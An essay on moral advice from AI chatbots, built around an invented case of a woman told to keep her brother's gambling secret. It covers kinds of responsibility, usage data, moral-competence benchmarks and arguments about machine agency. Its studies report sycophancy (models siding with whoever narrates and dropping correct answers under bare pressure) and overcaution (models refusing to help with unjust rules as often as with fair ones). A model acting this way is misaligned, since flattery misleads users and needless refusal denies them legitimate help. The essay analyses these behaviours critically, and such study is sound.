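# Moral advice from AI systems: who is responsible when it is wrong, and how it changes users' moral views

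## Asking an AI system what is right: the people involved and the kinds of responsibility

Moral advice is advice about what someone ought to do, or whether an act is right or wrong. People have long gone to relatives, friends, clergy and newspaper columnists for it. Many now also ask chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, which sometimes answer wrongly. A friend who gives bad moral advice can be reproached and can explain what he was thinking. A chatbot's answer may involve one company that built the system, another that sells access to it, and a user who decided to follow the answer. Philosophers also disagree about whether the system itself could be at fault, and whether in some cases nobody is. Asking a chatbot moral questions may also change the user's moral views.

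A chatbot's answers come from a language model, a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text continues. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing, including sermons, novels, advice columns and online quarrels, so the model picks up the ways people argue about right and wrong. People then rate or compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred sort more likely. Some developers also write down how they want the model to behave and train it to follow that document. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out such principles in its *Model Spec* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a "constitution" that it uses to create artificial training material and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). In an example from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*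 (2026), the model writes two responses to an invented request for relationship advice, and a second copy of the model grades how well the first keeps to the constitution.

OpenAI writes that its public models do not yet fully reflect its principles, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make the same admission about Claude in *Claude's Constitution*. So a chatbot can give moral advice that no employee wrote, read or approved, even though employees made many of the choices that led to it.

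### Dana's case

Dana's brother has gambled away his savings and asks her not to tell his wife. The wife is about to co-sign a loan with him, which would leave her owing the money if he cannot pay. Dana explains all this to a chatbot and asks what she should do. The chatbot answers that loyalty comes first. Dana keeps silent, and the wife signs the loan and loses her money.

The verdict, meaning the conclusion apart from the reasons for it, is that Dana should keep the secret. The reason is loyalty. Dana had told the system the fact that mattered most to the wife, so missing information about the loan cannot explain the answer.

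The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to the public in a product. These may be the same firm, as when Anthropic offers Claude in its own app, or different ones. Suppose Dana used a family-counselling app whose owner pays to use another company's model and has added an instruction to "support family bonds". The app's owner would then have influenced the answer in a way the developer might know nothing about.

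Dana is the user. The wife is an affected third party who bears the loss, although she took no part in the conversation and did not know it had happened. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction for Claude. They call businesses that build products on the model "operators", and they group operators and users together as "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to. The model should consider third parties' interests but not act on their behalf. The wife has the most to lose in Dana's case, yet she depends on how well the model weighs her interests when she cannot state them herself.

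The brother did more than anyone else to cause the loss. He gambled, hid it and let his wife sign. But more than one party can be responsible for the same wrong, so his guilt does not settle whether Dana or the companies are also to blame.

### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsible" has several senses, so two people arguing about who is responsible for the wife's loss may mean different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being held responsible for something from being a responsible person, which is a virtue, and from having a responsibility, which is an obligation. Dana's case requires a few more distinctions.

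**Causal responsibility** means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. If a different answer would have led Dana to warn the wife, the chatbot's answer is one of the causes of the loss, along with Dana's silence and her brother's gambling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he deserves blame. With real chatbots, even causation is hard to establish. Anthropic points out that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

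**The responsibility of a role** is a duty that comes with a position, such as a lawyer's duty to a client. Dana's ties to her brother and his wife give her duties to both, and she was in effect asking which duty should give way. A deployer that invites people to bring their family troubles to its product plausibly has duties too, such as testing it on conversations like Dana's before release.

Someone is **morally responsible** for what they did if it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand their reasons for it. Dana is plausibly responsible, because she knew about the loan and chose to say nothing. Whether a chatbot could be responsible depends on conditions such as whether it controls what it does and understands why it matters.

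Someone can be morally responsible in one sense but not in another. **Answerability** means that others can fairly ask someone to justify what they did. The wife can ask Dana why she kept quiet, and she can ask the developer why its model ranked a brother's secret above a warning. **Accountability** means that others can fairly blame or sanction someone for what they did. The wife might hear Dana out and conclude that a frightened sister who took bad advice does not deserve to lose a friendship over it. Dana would then be answerable but not seriously accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction, which the philosopher Gary Watson drew between attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it reflects something morally important about her, such as a virtue or a vice. Holding her accountable also exposes her to adverse treatment,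 which raises questions of fairness that merely attributing the act to her does not. Philosophers do not use these labels uniformly. David Shoemaker, for example, treats answerability as a distinct form of responsibility that concerns a person's evaluative judgements, while Angela Smith uses the same word for a view of moral responsibility in general.

**Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The wife might sue the deployer for the money she lost, and a court would apply legal tests, which can give different answers from the moral ones. Dana may owe the wife an apology without being legally liable to her.

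Many bad arguments confuse these senses. Someone who says "The chatbot caused the loss, so the chatbot is to blame" infers accountability from causation without giving a reason. Someone who says "Dana made the decision, so the company has nothing to explain" wrongly assumes that her accountability cancels the company's answerability. A company can owe an explanation for its product's output even when the user deserves most of the blame.

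### How often people ask

Counts of questions like Dana's are indirect, because researchers usually sort conversations by topic and a moral question can turn up under any topic. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out roughly 38,000 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of those conversations, and ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up the rest. This understates how much moral advice people seek, because the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic and would probably have put Dana's under relationships or finance.

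*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts messages to large language models (LLMs) by what the user wanted from the model. It uses the term "oracle" use for cases where someone asks the model to judge or decide a personal matter that has no agreed right answer. For each of four tasks, the typology pairs an oracle role with a non-oracle one. The questions below are ones Dana might have asked.

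| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is he hiding this because he is ashamed?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain why he is hiding it?" |
| Normative judgement | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to keep his secret?" | Deliberator: "What speaks for and against keeping it?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I tell his wife?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
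| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a message to his wife for me." | Editor: "Make my message to her kinder." |

Moral advice falls mostly under the Evaluator and Decision-maker roles, but Evaluator also includes predictions, such as whether a relationship will improve, and Decision-maker also includes requests for fitness goals. Cheng and colleagues do not report a separate share for moral judgements.

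They used a language model to sort public prompts according to the typology. Of these, 60,376 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, which the researchers had already filtered for prompts with some personal or subjective element. Another 8,526 came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. The model placed 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts in one of the eight roles. The rest were things like coding, factual questions and fiction.

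When people asked about the meaning of a situation or about right and wrong (the first two rows of the table), more than 90% of their requests were for the answer itself, and very few were for the considerations on each side. Requests about which action to choose were split much more evenly, with about 45% asking the model to decide. The labels for normative questions look fairly sound. Two human annotators each agreed with 27 of the 30 Evaluator labels they checked, and they would also have labeled as Evaluator several messages that the classifier had labeled Interpreter.

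Whether such requests became more common between 2023 and 2026 depends on whether they are measured as a share of personal questions or of all messages. In WildChat, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. Evaluator requests grew as a share of personal questions, but the growth is not statistically significant when each user counts equally. Clearer evidence comes from 52 people who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Compared with each person's own earlier habits, the odds that a personal question asked for a judgement or decision rose by about 40% a year. Oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all the donors' messages. The donors were sending about twice as many messages each year, and requests for ghost-writing fell.

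For moral advice, the relevant trend is the growth in requests for an Evaluator's judgement. From September 2024 to August 2026, the odds that a donor's message asked for one doubled each year for messages about relationships and rose by about 80% a year for messages about work and learning. But the donors were a small and unusual group. Of 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified, in part because they already used a chatbot regularly for personal matters, and 52 finished. The earliest months of the record contain only 82 messages, from three people. The figures are decent evidence that keen users came to ask for more judgements, but weak evidence about everyone else.

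When asked why they take personal questions to a chatbot, 81% of the donors said that it is available when they need it, and 58% said that it feels less judgemental than a person. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision of their own with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of messages to the "human". Both partners were language models, and the researchers had told one to act like a person, so its manner may explain some of the gap.

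*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of conversations in which users repeatedly asked an AI model for permission and approval. The conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than two hundred. Users asked about spending, dating, drug use and careers, with questions such as "am I doing the right thing". They received answers about what they "should" and "must" do, and often adopted the model's standards.

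People seem to be poor judges of how they use these systems. Before seeing any analysis, the 52 donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group they ranked Deliberator second, but it came second to last in their messages. The wording may explain part of this mismatch, since the survey described that role as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment", which would fit many ordinary searches. After seeing the analysis of their own messages, 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate, and about two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI". Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they meant to ask it for fewer judgements and decisions, though the researchers did not check whether they did. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions,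 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

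## What counts as a wrong moral answer

It is fair to blame a company for a chatbot's moral answer only if the answer was wrong. We can identify some faults in a moral answer without first proving which moral view is true. But a reference book that settles the date of a battle can't settle whether a chatbot should have told a user that loyalty to her brother comes first. If someone merely disagrees with that advice, the company could fairly reply that many decent people put family first.

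### Five faults

The most obvious kind of wrong answer is one based on a mistake about the facts of the case. Suppose the chatbot had told Dana that a co-signer owes nothing if the borrower fails to pay. This is false, so advice based on it is unjustified, whatever one thinks of loyalty, though the verdict might still be right by luck.

An answer can also get its facts right but overlook one that matters morally, which in Dana's case is the loan. A reply that discusses trust between siblings but never mentions the loan misses what the wife stands to lose. A reply that calls the loan a serious reason to warn her, but suggests giving the brother a day to confess first, has taken the loan into account, so a critic would have to argue about how much it should count. Philosophers who test language models call the ability to pick out morally relevant facts "moral sensitivity".

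A chatbot that contradicts itself about the same case has also given at least one wrong answer. Suppose Dana asks the same question on two days, and the chatbot tells her first that she must keep the secret and then that she must warn the wife. If either course were acceptable, the chatbot should have said so both times. ChatGPT has contradicted itself in this way about the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several.

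Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answers they want. In moral advice, it means favoring the user's side because it is the user's. One can test for it by keeping the facts fixed and changing who asks. If Dana, her brother and his wife each describe the same facts and the chatbot tells each of them they are in the right, its answer depends on who is asking. A sycophantic answer can be correct, since users are sometimes right, but the user's wishes are a bad reason to give it.

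Finally, some verdicts are wrong according to almost every moral view. Few, if any, religious traditions or ethical theories would approve of the chatbot advising Dana to hurry the wife into signing and then ask her brother for a cut of the money.

"Keep the secret" is less extreme. Many people would agree with it if there were no loan. Given the loan, most would probably want the wife to know, but someone who thinks siblings owe each other a great deal could still defend silence. The advice is therefore closer to a verdict that reasonable people dispute, which is not a fault in itself. The wife has a better complaint if the chatbot ignored the loan when it reached that verdict.

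### Realism, relativism and pluralism

Whether a disputed moral verdict can be mistaken is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For them, an answer about Dana's duty can be wrong in much the way a date can, even if every reader agrees with it. But realism does not provide a way to find the mistake, and agreement does not prove that an answer is true, since many societies once accepted slavery.

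Moral relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a society or a single person. A relativist who calls the chatbot's answer mistaken must therefore say by whose standard, since Dana's may differ from the wife's. Some answers are still worse than others. If Dana believes that letting someone sign without knowing the relevant facts is a betrayal, then "keep quiet" is a mistake by her own standard.

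The word "pluralism" covers two ideas. Value pluralists think there are several basic values, such as loyalty and honesty, with no common scale for ranking them, so some conflicts have more than one defensible resolution. The political philosopher John Rawls wrote about reasonable pluralism, the fact that people who think carefully and in good faith continue to disagree. This is a claim about people, so a realist can accept it. Pluralists of both kinds call an answer wrong when no one could reasonably defend it.

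All three camps can object to a factual mistake or to overlooking the loan, since nearly any standard a relativist might pick gives some weight to ruining a relative. All three also count contradiction as a fault. A relativist could excuse two opposite answers if the standard had changed in between, but Dana is the same person on both days.

A relativist who ties moral truth to the individual has more trouble explaining why sycophantic answers are wrong, because if "right" means right by the user's standard, agreeing with each user may look like accuracy. But what people want to hear often differs from what their standards imply. Dana may hope to be told she can stay silent, yet believe, when she thinks about it, that silence is wrong.

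The three camps also condemn a verdict that nearly everyone rejects, but for different reasons. A realist treats the rejection as strong evidence of error, though not proof. A pluralist considers the verdict outside the range of defensible answers. A relativist can call it false by almost every standard, but not by the standard of a group that accepts it. Except in that relativist case, a critic can make any of the five complaints without settling metaethics. Only the complaint that a disputed verdict is mistaken requires a theory of moral truth.

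### Can anyone score a verdict?

Few studies of language models' moral competence have checked whether a model's verdict falls within acceptable bounds. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated this competence and found only 10 that did so. All but one of the 69 papers tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgements of paid online workers.

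Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable pluralism undermines the reference answers, because reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity. A researcher who wants a single correct answer must combine many people's judgements, and different methods give different results. The combined judgement may also be inconsistent. Suppose three of Dana's relatives agree that she must tell the wife if and only if the wife has a right to know and it is Dana's responsibility to tell her.

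| | Does the wife have a right to know? | If so, does it fall to Dana to tell her? | Must Dana tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncle | Yes | No | No |
| Cousin | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each relative's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for telling and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained to match the majority on each question would learn inconsistent answers.

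*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) also argues, on grounds that even a realist could accept, that predicting popular moral verdicts is different from reasoning well about morality. The paper compares this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

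Snoswell and colleagues propose replacing reference answers with four requirements: a model's verdicts should fall in an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable.

Snoswell and colleagues accept that some verdicts are plainly wrong, and that disagreement about hard cases does not extend to easy ones. They say that moral ground truth is out of reach "in general, outside of extreme cases", and they want models to avoid unreasonable verdicts. Checking for those still requires scoring verdicts, at least as inside or outside the reasonable range. Their argument therefore allows marking a model down for approving of genocide, but not for favouring loyalty in a close case.

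Seth Lazar counts a response as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. He admits in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that some unpleasant views pass this test, such as that of a libertarian who bases all of morality on selfish non-interference. He thinks that is fine for ordinary people but wonders whether much more powerful AI systems should meet a higher standard. A moral realist worries instead that societies have accepted terrible things. Requiring good reasoning helps with that only if the people judging the reasoning can see past the assumptions of their own time.

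### Delphi

Delphi, an early public system for moral verdicts, had trouble at the extremes. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, put it online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action and got back a short judgement such as "It's okay". Delphi had learned to predict people's moral judgements and could take some context into account. In an example from Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it called ignoring a phone call from one's boss bad, and still bad "during workdays", but justifiable for someone in a meeting.

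Other verdicts were odd. Nautilus reported that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, recorded that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. The verdicts on presents are debatable, but visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgements out of the system. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything.

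Delphi's makers pointed out that it struggled with acts that might be illegal. They wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency might excuse it, so the system could not simply learn that breaking the law is always wrong.

A 90% rate of agreement with people doesn't show how serious the errors in the other 10% are, because misjudging a quarrel over presents and approving of genocide each count as one miss. Years after Delphi's release, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, presented it as a study of both the promise and the limits of teaching morality to machines. They acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and its biases, and noted that millions of people were already using chatbots and other AI systems as decision aids.

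### Do models notice what matters?

Later tests have focused more on the reasons behind verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, six models and members of the public analysed twelve short dilemmas from published collections, and 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs. Every model matched or outperformed the public on all five skills tested, including spotting and weighing the relevant facts. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases that avoided morally loaded language and included irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at spotting the relevant facts. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. Twelve cases is a small set, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also picked the best human response to each case, which made the human responses harder to beat.

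A larger test by much of the same team had more favourable results for newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 invented cases. They then repeated the task after adding irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat history. They scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the same case with and without the additions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

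Kilov and colleagues point out that stability does not show correctness. A model that missed the loan in Dana's case both times would pass a stability test. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and his co-authors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued more broadly in *Nature* in 2026 that current tests do not prove moral competence.

The finding also seems to conflict with *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which supplied the emotional stories. That study found that such stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases, although the effect was smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the other models tested. Both results could be true, because the studies used different models, and a model may list the same considerations in two answers but weigh them differently.

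*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote a checklist of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models' free-form analyses earned only about 60–75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the checklists for 100 cases, and those from three leading models captured 83.6–89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists. But four small, older models managed 81.2–86.2%, which suggests that the task is easy or that the AI model doing the marking was lenient.

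They also had GPT-5.4 reword the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it classified as too narrow, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria bundled several demands into one. But looser criteria are easier to meet, so the rise is a fair correction only to the extent that the lost detail didn't matter.

Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a checklist and scored 70.9% when it simply analysed the same cases. For someone in Dana's position, this gap may matter most, because a model may be able to list "the wife's financial risk" on request and still leave it out of its advice.

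Lazar also describes an experiment that tested whether AI models would help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm no one. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok made the opposite error and helped with many harmful requests as well. Claude and Gemini told the cases apart better. Refusing without regard to a rule's injustice also overlooks a morally relevant fact. Lazar co-authored most of the studies here that reach hopeful conclusions, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them.

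### Different verdicts on the same case

Contradictions in a model's moral judgments are easier to measure than errors, because nobody has to know the right answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the posts in eleven ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged, and the four models judged them again, giving about 129,000 more verdicts.

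Trivial edits to a post, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models were given an identical post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect, at 27.3%. The models also used more confident language when judging third-person versions.

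Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were the least stable. "No one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other person at fault". On average, these verdicts flipped 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one side. (The paper once gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", but the ratio of 2.7 fits 54.0%.) Of all the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

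Some of these flips may be defensible. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that changing the point of view can subtly change how responsible or distant someone seems, which may matter morally. And when two verdicts are both reasonable, switching between them doesn't necessarily replace a right answer with a wrong one. But the user sees only one verdict and usually can't know that different wording would have produced another.

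The instructions affected the verdicts even more than the story did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Giving the models the bare story, with no instruction to judge anyone, changed 55.0%. This last condition is the closest to how Dana would ask, but its figure is the roughest, because a model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, and two people who checked a sample of its work agreed with each other on only 66% of the labels. Models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

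A model can also be inconsistent across cases. Lazar reports an experiment with 100 "ladders", each a set of seven statements in which one morally relevant feature grows step by step. A coherent judge should favour a statement more as the feature grows. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model without the later stages of training scored 10%.

### Siding with the user and yielding to pressure

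Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 study of sycophancy, which found that in nearly half of the cases from the same forum, models affirmed whichever side of the conflict they heard. Their own results are more mixed. When the narrator added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models became slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models first found no one at fault, but three blamed him after he declared himself innocent.

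So the models did not simply favour narrators who justified themselves. But they blamed the narrator in only 9.2% of replies when given the story with no request for a verdict, compared with 38.2% when told to judge. Many replies offered support and practical tips instead. This could be sycophancy or ordinary reluctance to blame someone who has not clearly asked for a judgement.

Sometimes a model should give in, because the person pushing back is right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore tested how models respond to pressure towards both right and wrong answers. They gave nine models 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. Then they added a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or a large majority favoured one of the answers. The harmful compliance rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandoned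 when the note favoured the wrong answer. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected when the note favoured the right one. If the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate is above 1, the model gives in more readily when doing so improves its answer.

The ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions but was 1.04 on moral questions, where the models gave up 37.1% of correct answers and fixed 36.8% of wrong ones. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness". Asking the models to reason briefly first raised both rates to about 51%. Telling them to judge independently cut the rates to 16.3% and 17.2%, so the models resisted good corrections about as much as bad ones.

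The moral result has a serious weakness. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the split between "correct" and "wrong" answers is effectively random, and pressure should overturn both kinds equally often. The ratio would then be near 1 even for a model that resists bad pressure well on questions it understands. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but accuracy was still only about 51%. All nine models, from a very small one to GPT-4o, scored close to chance, so the fault may lie in the questions or the benchmark's answers.

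The study gives better evidence of how readily models yield to claims made without reasons. Under misleading pressure on moral questions, GPT-4o-mini gave up 68.2% of its correct answers, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o and 10.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

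## Whether the system itself can be responsible

Most philosophers who have considered the question think it would be a mistake to blame the chatbot for telling Dana that loyalty comes first. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) describes a near consensus that machines are not moral agents, although the writers it quotes disagree about why. If chatbots fall short because they remember too little, a better product might qualify in a few years, but it might never qualify if the reason is that chatbots have no body or no feelings.

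### The usual conditions

Philosophers usually require three things before they blame someone: she controlled what she did, she knew what she was doing, and she could recognise moral reasons and act on them. A sleepwalker fails the first condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial fails the second, and a toddler fails the third.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires a kind of control that depends on sensitivity to reasons. Through the process that produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation, the person must be able to recognize reasons in an understandable pattern, including moral ones, and at least some of those reasons must be able to change what she does. The process must also be her own, which it becomes when she comes to see herself as an agent whom others can fairly praise and blame.

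In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through blame, arguing that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that other people show us. If someone steps on our hand, it can hurt just as much whether they slipped or did it on purpose, but we resent them only if they did it on purpose. With very young children and people with severe mental illness, we often suspend resentment and think about how to manage or treat them.

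Language models are fairly sensitive to reasons. One could test Dana's chatbot by changing her story so that the wife is about to sign for $500 in one version and for the value of her house in another. If the advice shifts towards warning the wife when more money is at stake, the process that produces it responds to at least one moral reason. The studies in the previous section suggest that current models respond to such reasons, but unevenly. People also respond unevenly, and Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfection.

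Ownership is harder to establish for a model. The counselling app's operator can shift the chatbot's advice by adding one instruction, "support family bonds", and the chatbot has no settled view of its own to counter it. Parents also shape their children's values, but children are praised and blamed for years and learn to expect it.

On awareness, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that models may partly understand many of the words they use. Fully understanding "red" may require having seen red things, but understanding "wrong" seems to depend more on drawing the right inferences. They also cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering those patterns made the models treat false statements as true. This suggests that the models have something a little like beliefs, but it does not show that they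 are conscious.

Strawson's test is the hardest for a chatbot to pass. The wife would resent Dana if she thought Dana did not care what happened to her. To resent the chatbot in the same way, she would have to think it could have cared. Anthropic trains Claude to consider third parties, so Claude's answers can look considerate. But if a chatbot has no concern for anyone, its advice does not show contempt for the wife.

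### The case against, premise by premise

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets out a full argument against holding language models responsible. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Only an agent that commits itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to treat one's actions as one's own.
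3. An agent with these abilities has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who lies with one who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the lie expresses a commitment to a course of action. The second premise rests on a distinction between two ways of being about something. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but has not made a mistake.

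Under the third premise, free will does not require randomness. Someone who weighs competing reasons and acts on the best of them is free in the relevant sense, even if a physicist could have predicted her choice.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. At each step, a model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one, often partly at random. This process, called sampling, is why Dana might get different answers on different days. Keshet argues that such variation is not a choice between alternatives. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it produces that reasoning in the same way. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as its own view.

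Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but this settles less than the paper's title suggests. A developer can turn off the randomness so that the model always produces the most likely continuation, and the question of whether the model is an agent would be the same.

Keshet's weakest step is to infer from how models work that they have no reasons. Keshet writes that statistical correlations govern their behaviour, "rather than reasons-responsive control", but a process can be statistical at one level and respond to reasons at another. A neuroscientist could describe Dana's deliberation as cells firing, without mentioning loyalty or loans, and that would not prove that she had no reasons. Keshet considers functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, and replies that matching inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But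 functionalists also care about how the system is organised inside, and Marks and Tegmark's experiments are evidence about that organisation.

Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with no sampling involved. This description leaves out the later stage of training on rated answers, although that stage does not turn a model into a moral agent.

The point about ownership is stronger. If the chatbot tells Dana to keep the secret and tells the wife's best friend to reveal it, it doesn't have to account for the first answer when it gives the second. A company could build a product that remembers its past advice and defends or retracts it. Keshet would still say that such a product only simulates commitment, and no experiment so far could settle that disagreement.

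Sparrow and Flenady reach the same conclusion with a different argument. To be responsible, they argue, something must be capable of remorse, and it must make sense to punish it. We tell remorse from mere annoyance at the consequences by people's faces and voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They think no amount of behaviour from a machine would be enough, though they admit that tying responsibility to bodies is controversial. But we accept remorse in a letter from someone we have never met. They could answer that we trust the letter because we know what kind of creature wrote it, but that does not explain why a being with real feelings and no face could not be guilty of anything.

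### The case for some responsibility

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules it operates by. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They called such agents accountable but not responsible. By "accountable" they meant roughly that an agent is the source of the harm and that people may correct, disconnect or delete it. This is much weaker than accountability as defined earlier, which involves deserving blame.

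This is a good reason to examine the chatbot as well as the people around it. If it keeps giving Dana's answer to others, someone should retrain it or take it offline. But that would not be a punishment, just as recalibrating a faulty thermometer is not. Floridi and Sanders make it easier for machines to count as moral agents by dropping most of the qualities the wife would want a moral agent to have.

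Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) compares AI systems to companies, which we hold responsible although few people think a company has feelings of its own. A company can pursue goals, gather information and form judgements about what it ought to do, and those judgements can differ from its members'. For example, if Dana's three relatives from the earlier example formed a committee whose judgements had to be consistent, it might have to conclude that she must tell the wife, although most of its members think she need not. List tentatively argues that an AI system could also be a responsible agent if it were built to make moral judgements and act on them. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes roles only if the systems meet that standard or someone else has accepted liability.

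However, a company is made of people. When it admits a wrong, some of them can feel ashamed, explain what happened and change how they work. It also has money to compensate its victims. Without the people and the money, it is much less clear what holding a company responsible would achieve, and Dana's chatbot has neither. List could reply that the law might one day require AI systems to carry funds or insurance. That would compensate the wife, but it would not by itself make it fitting to blame the system.

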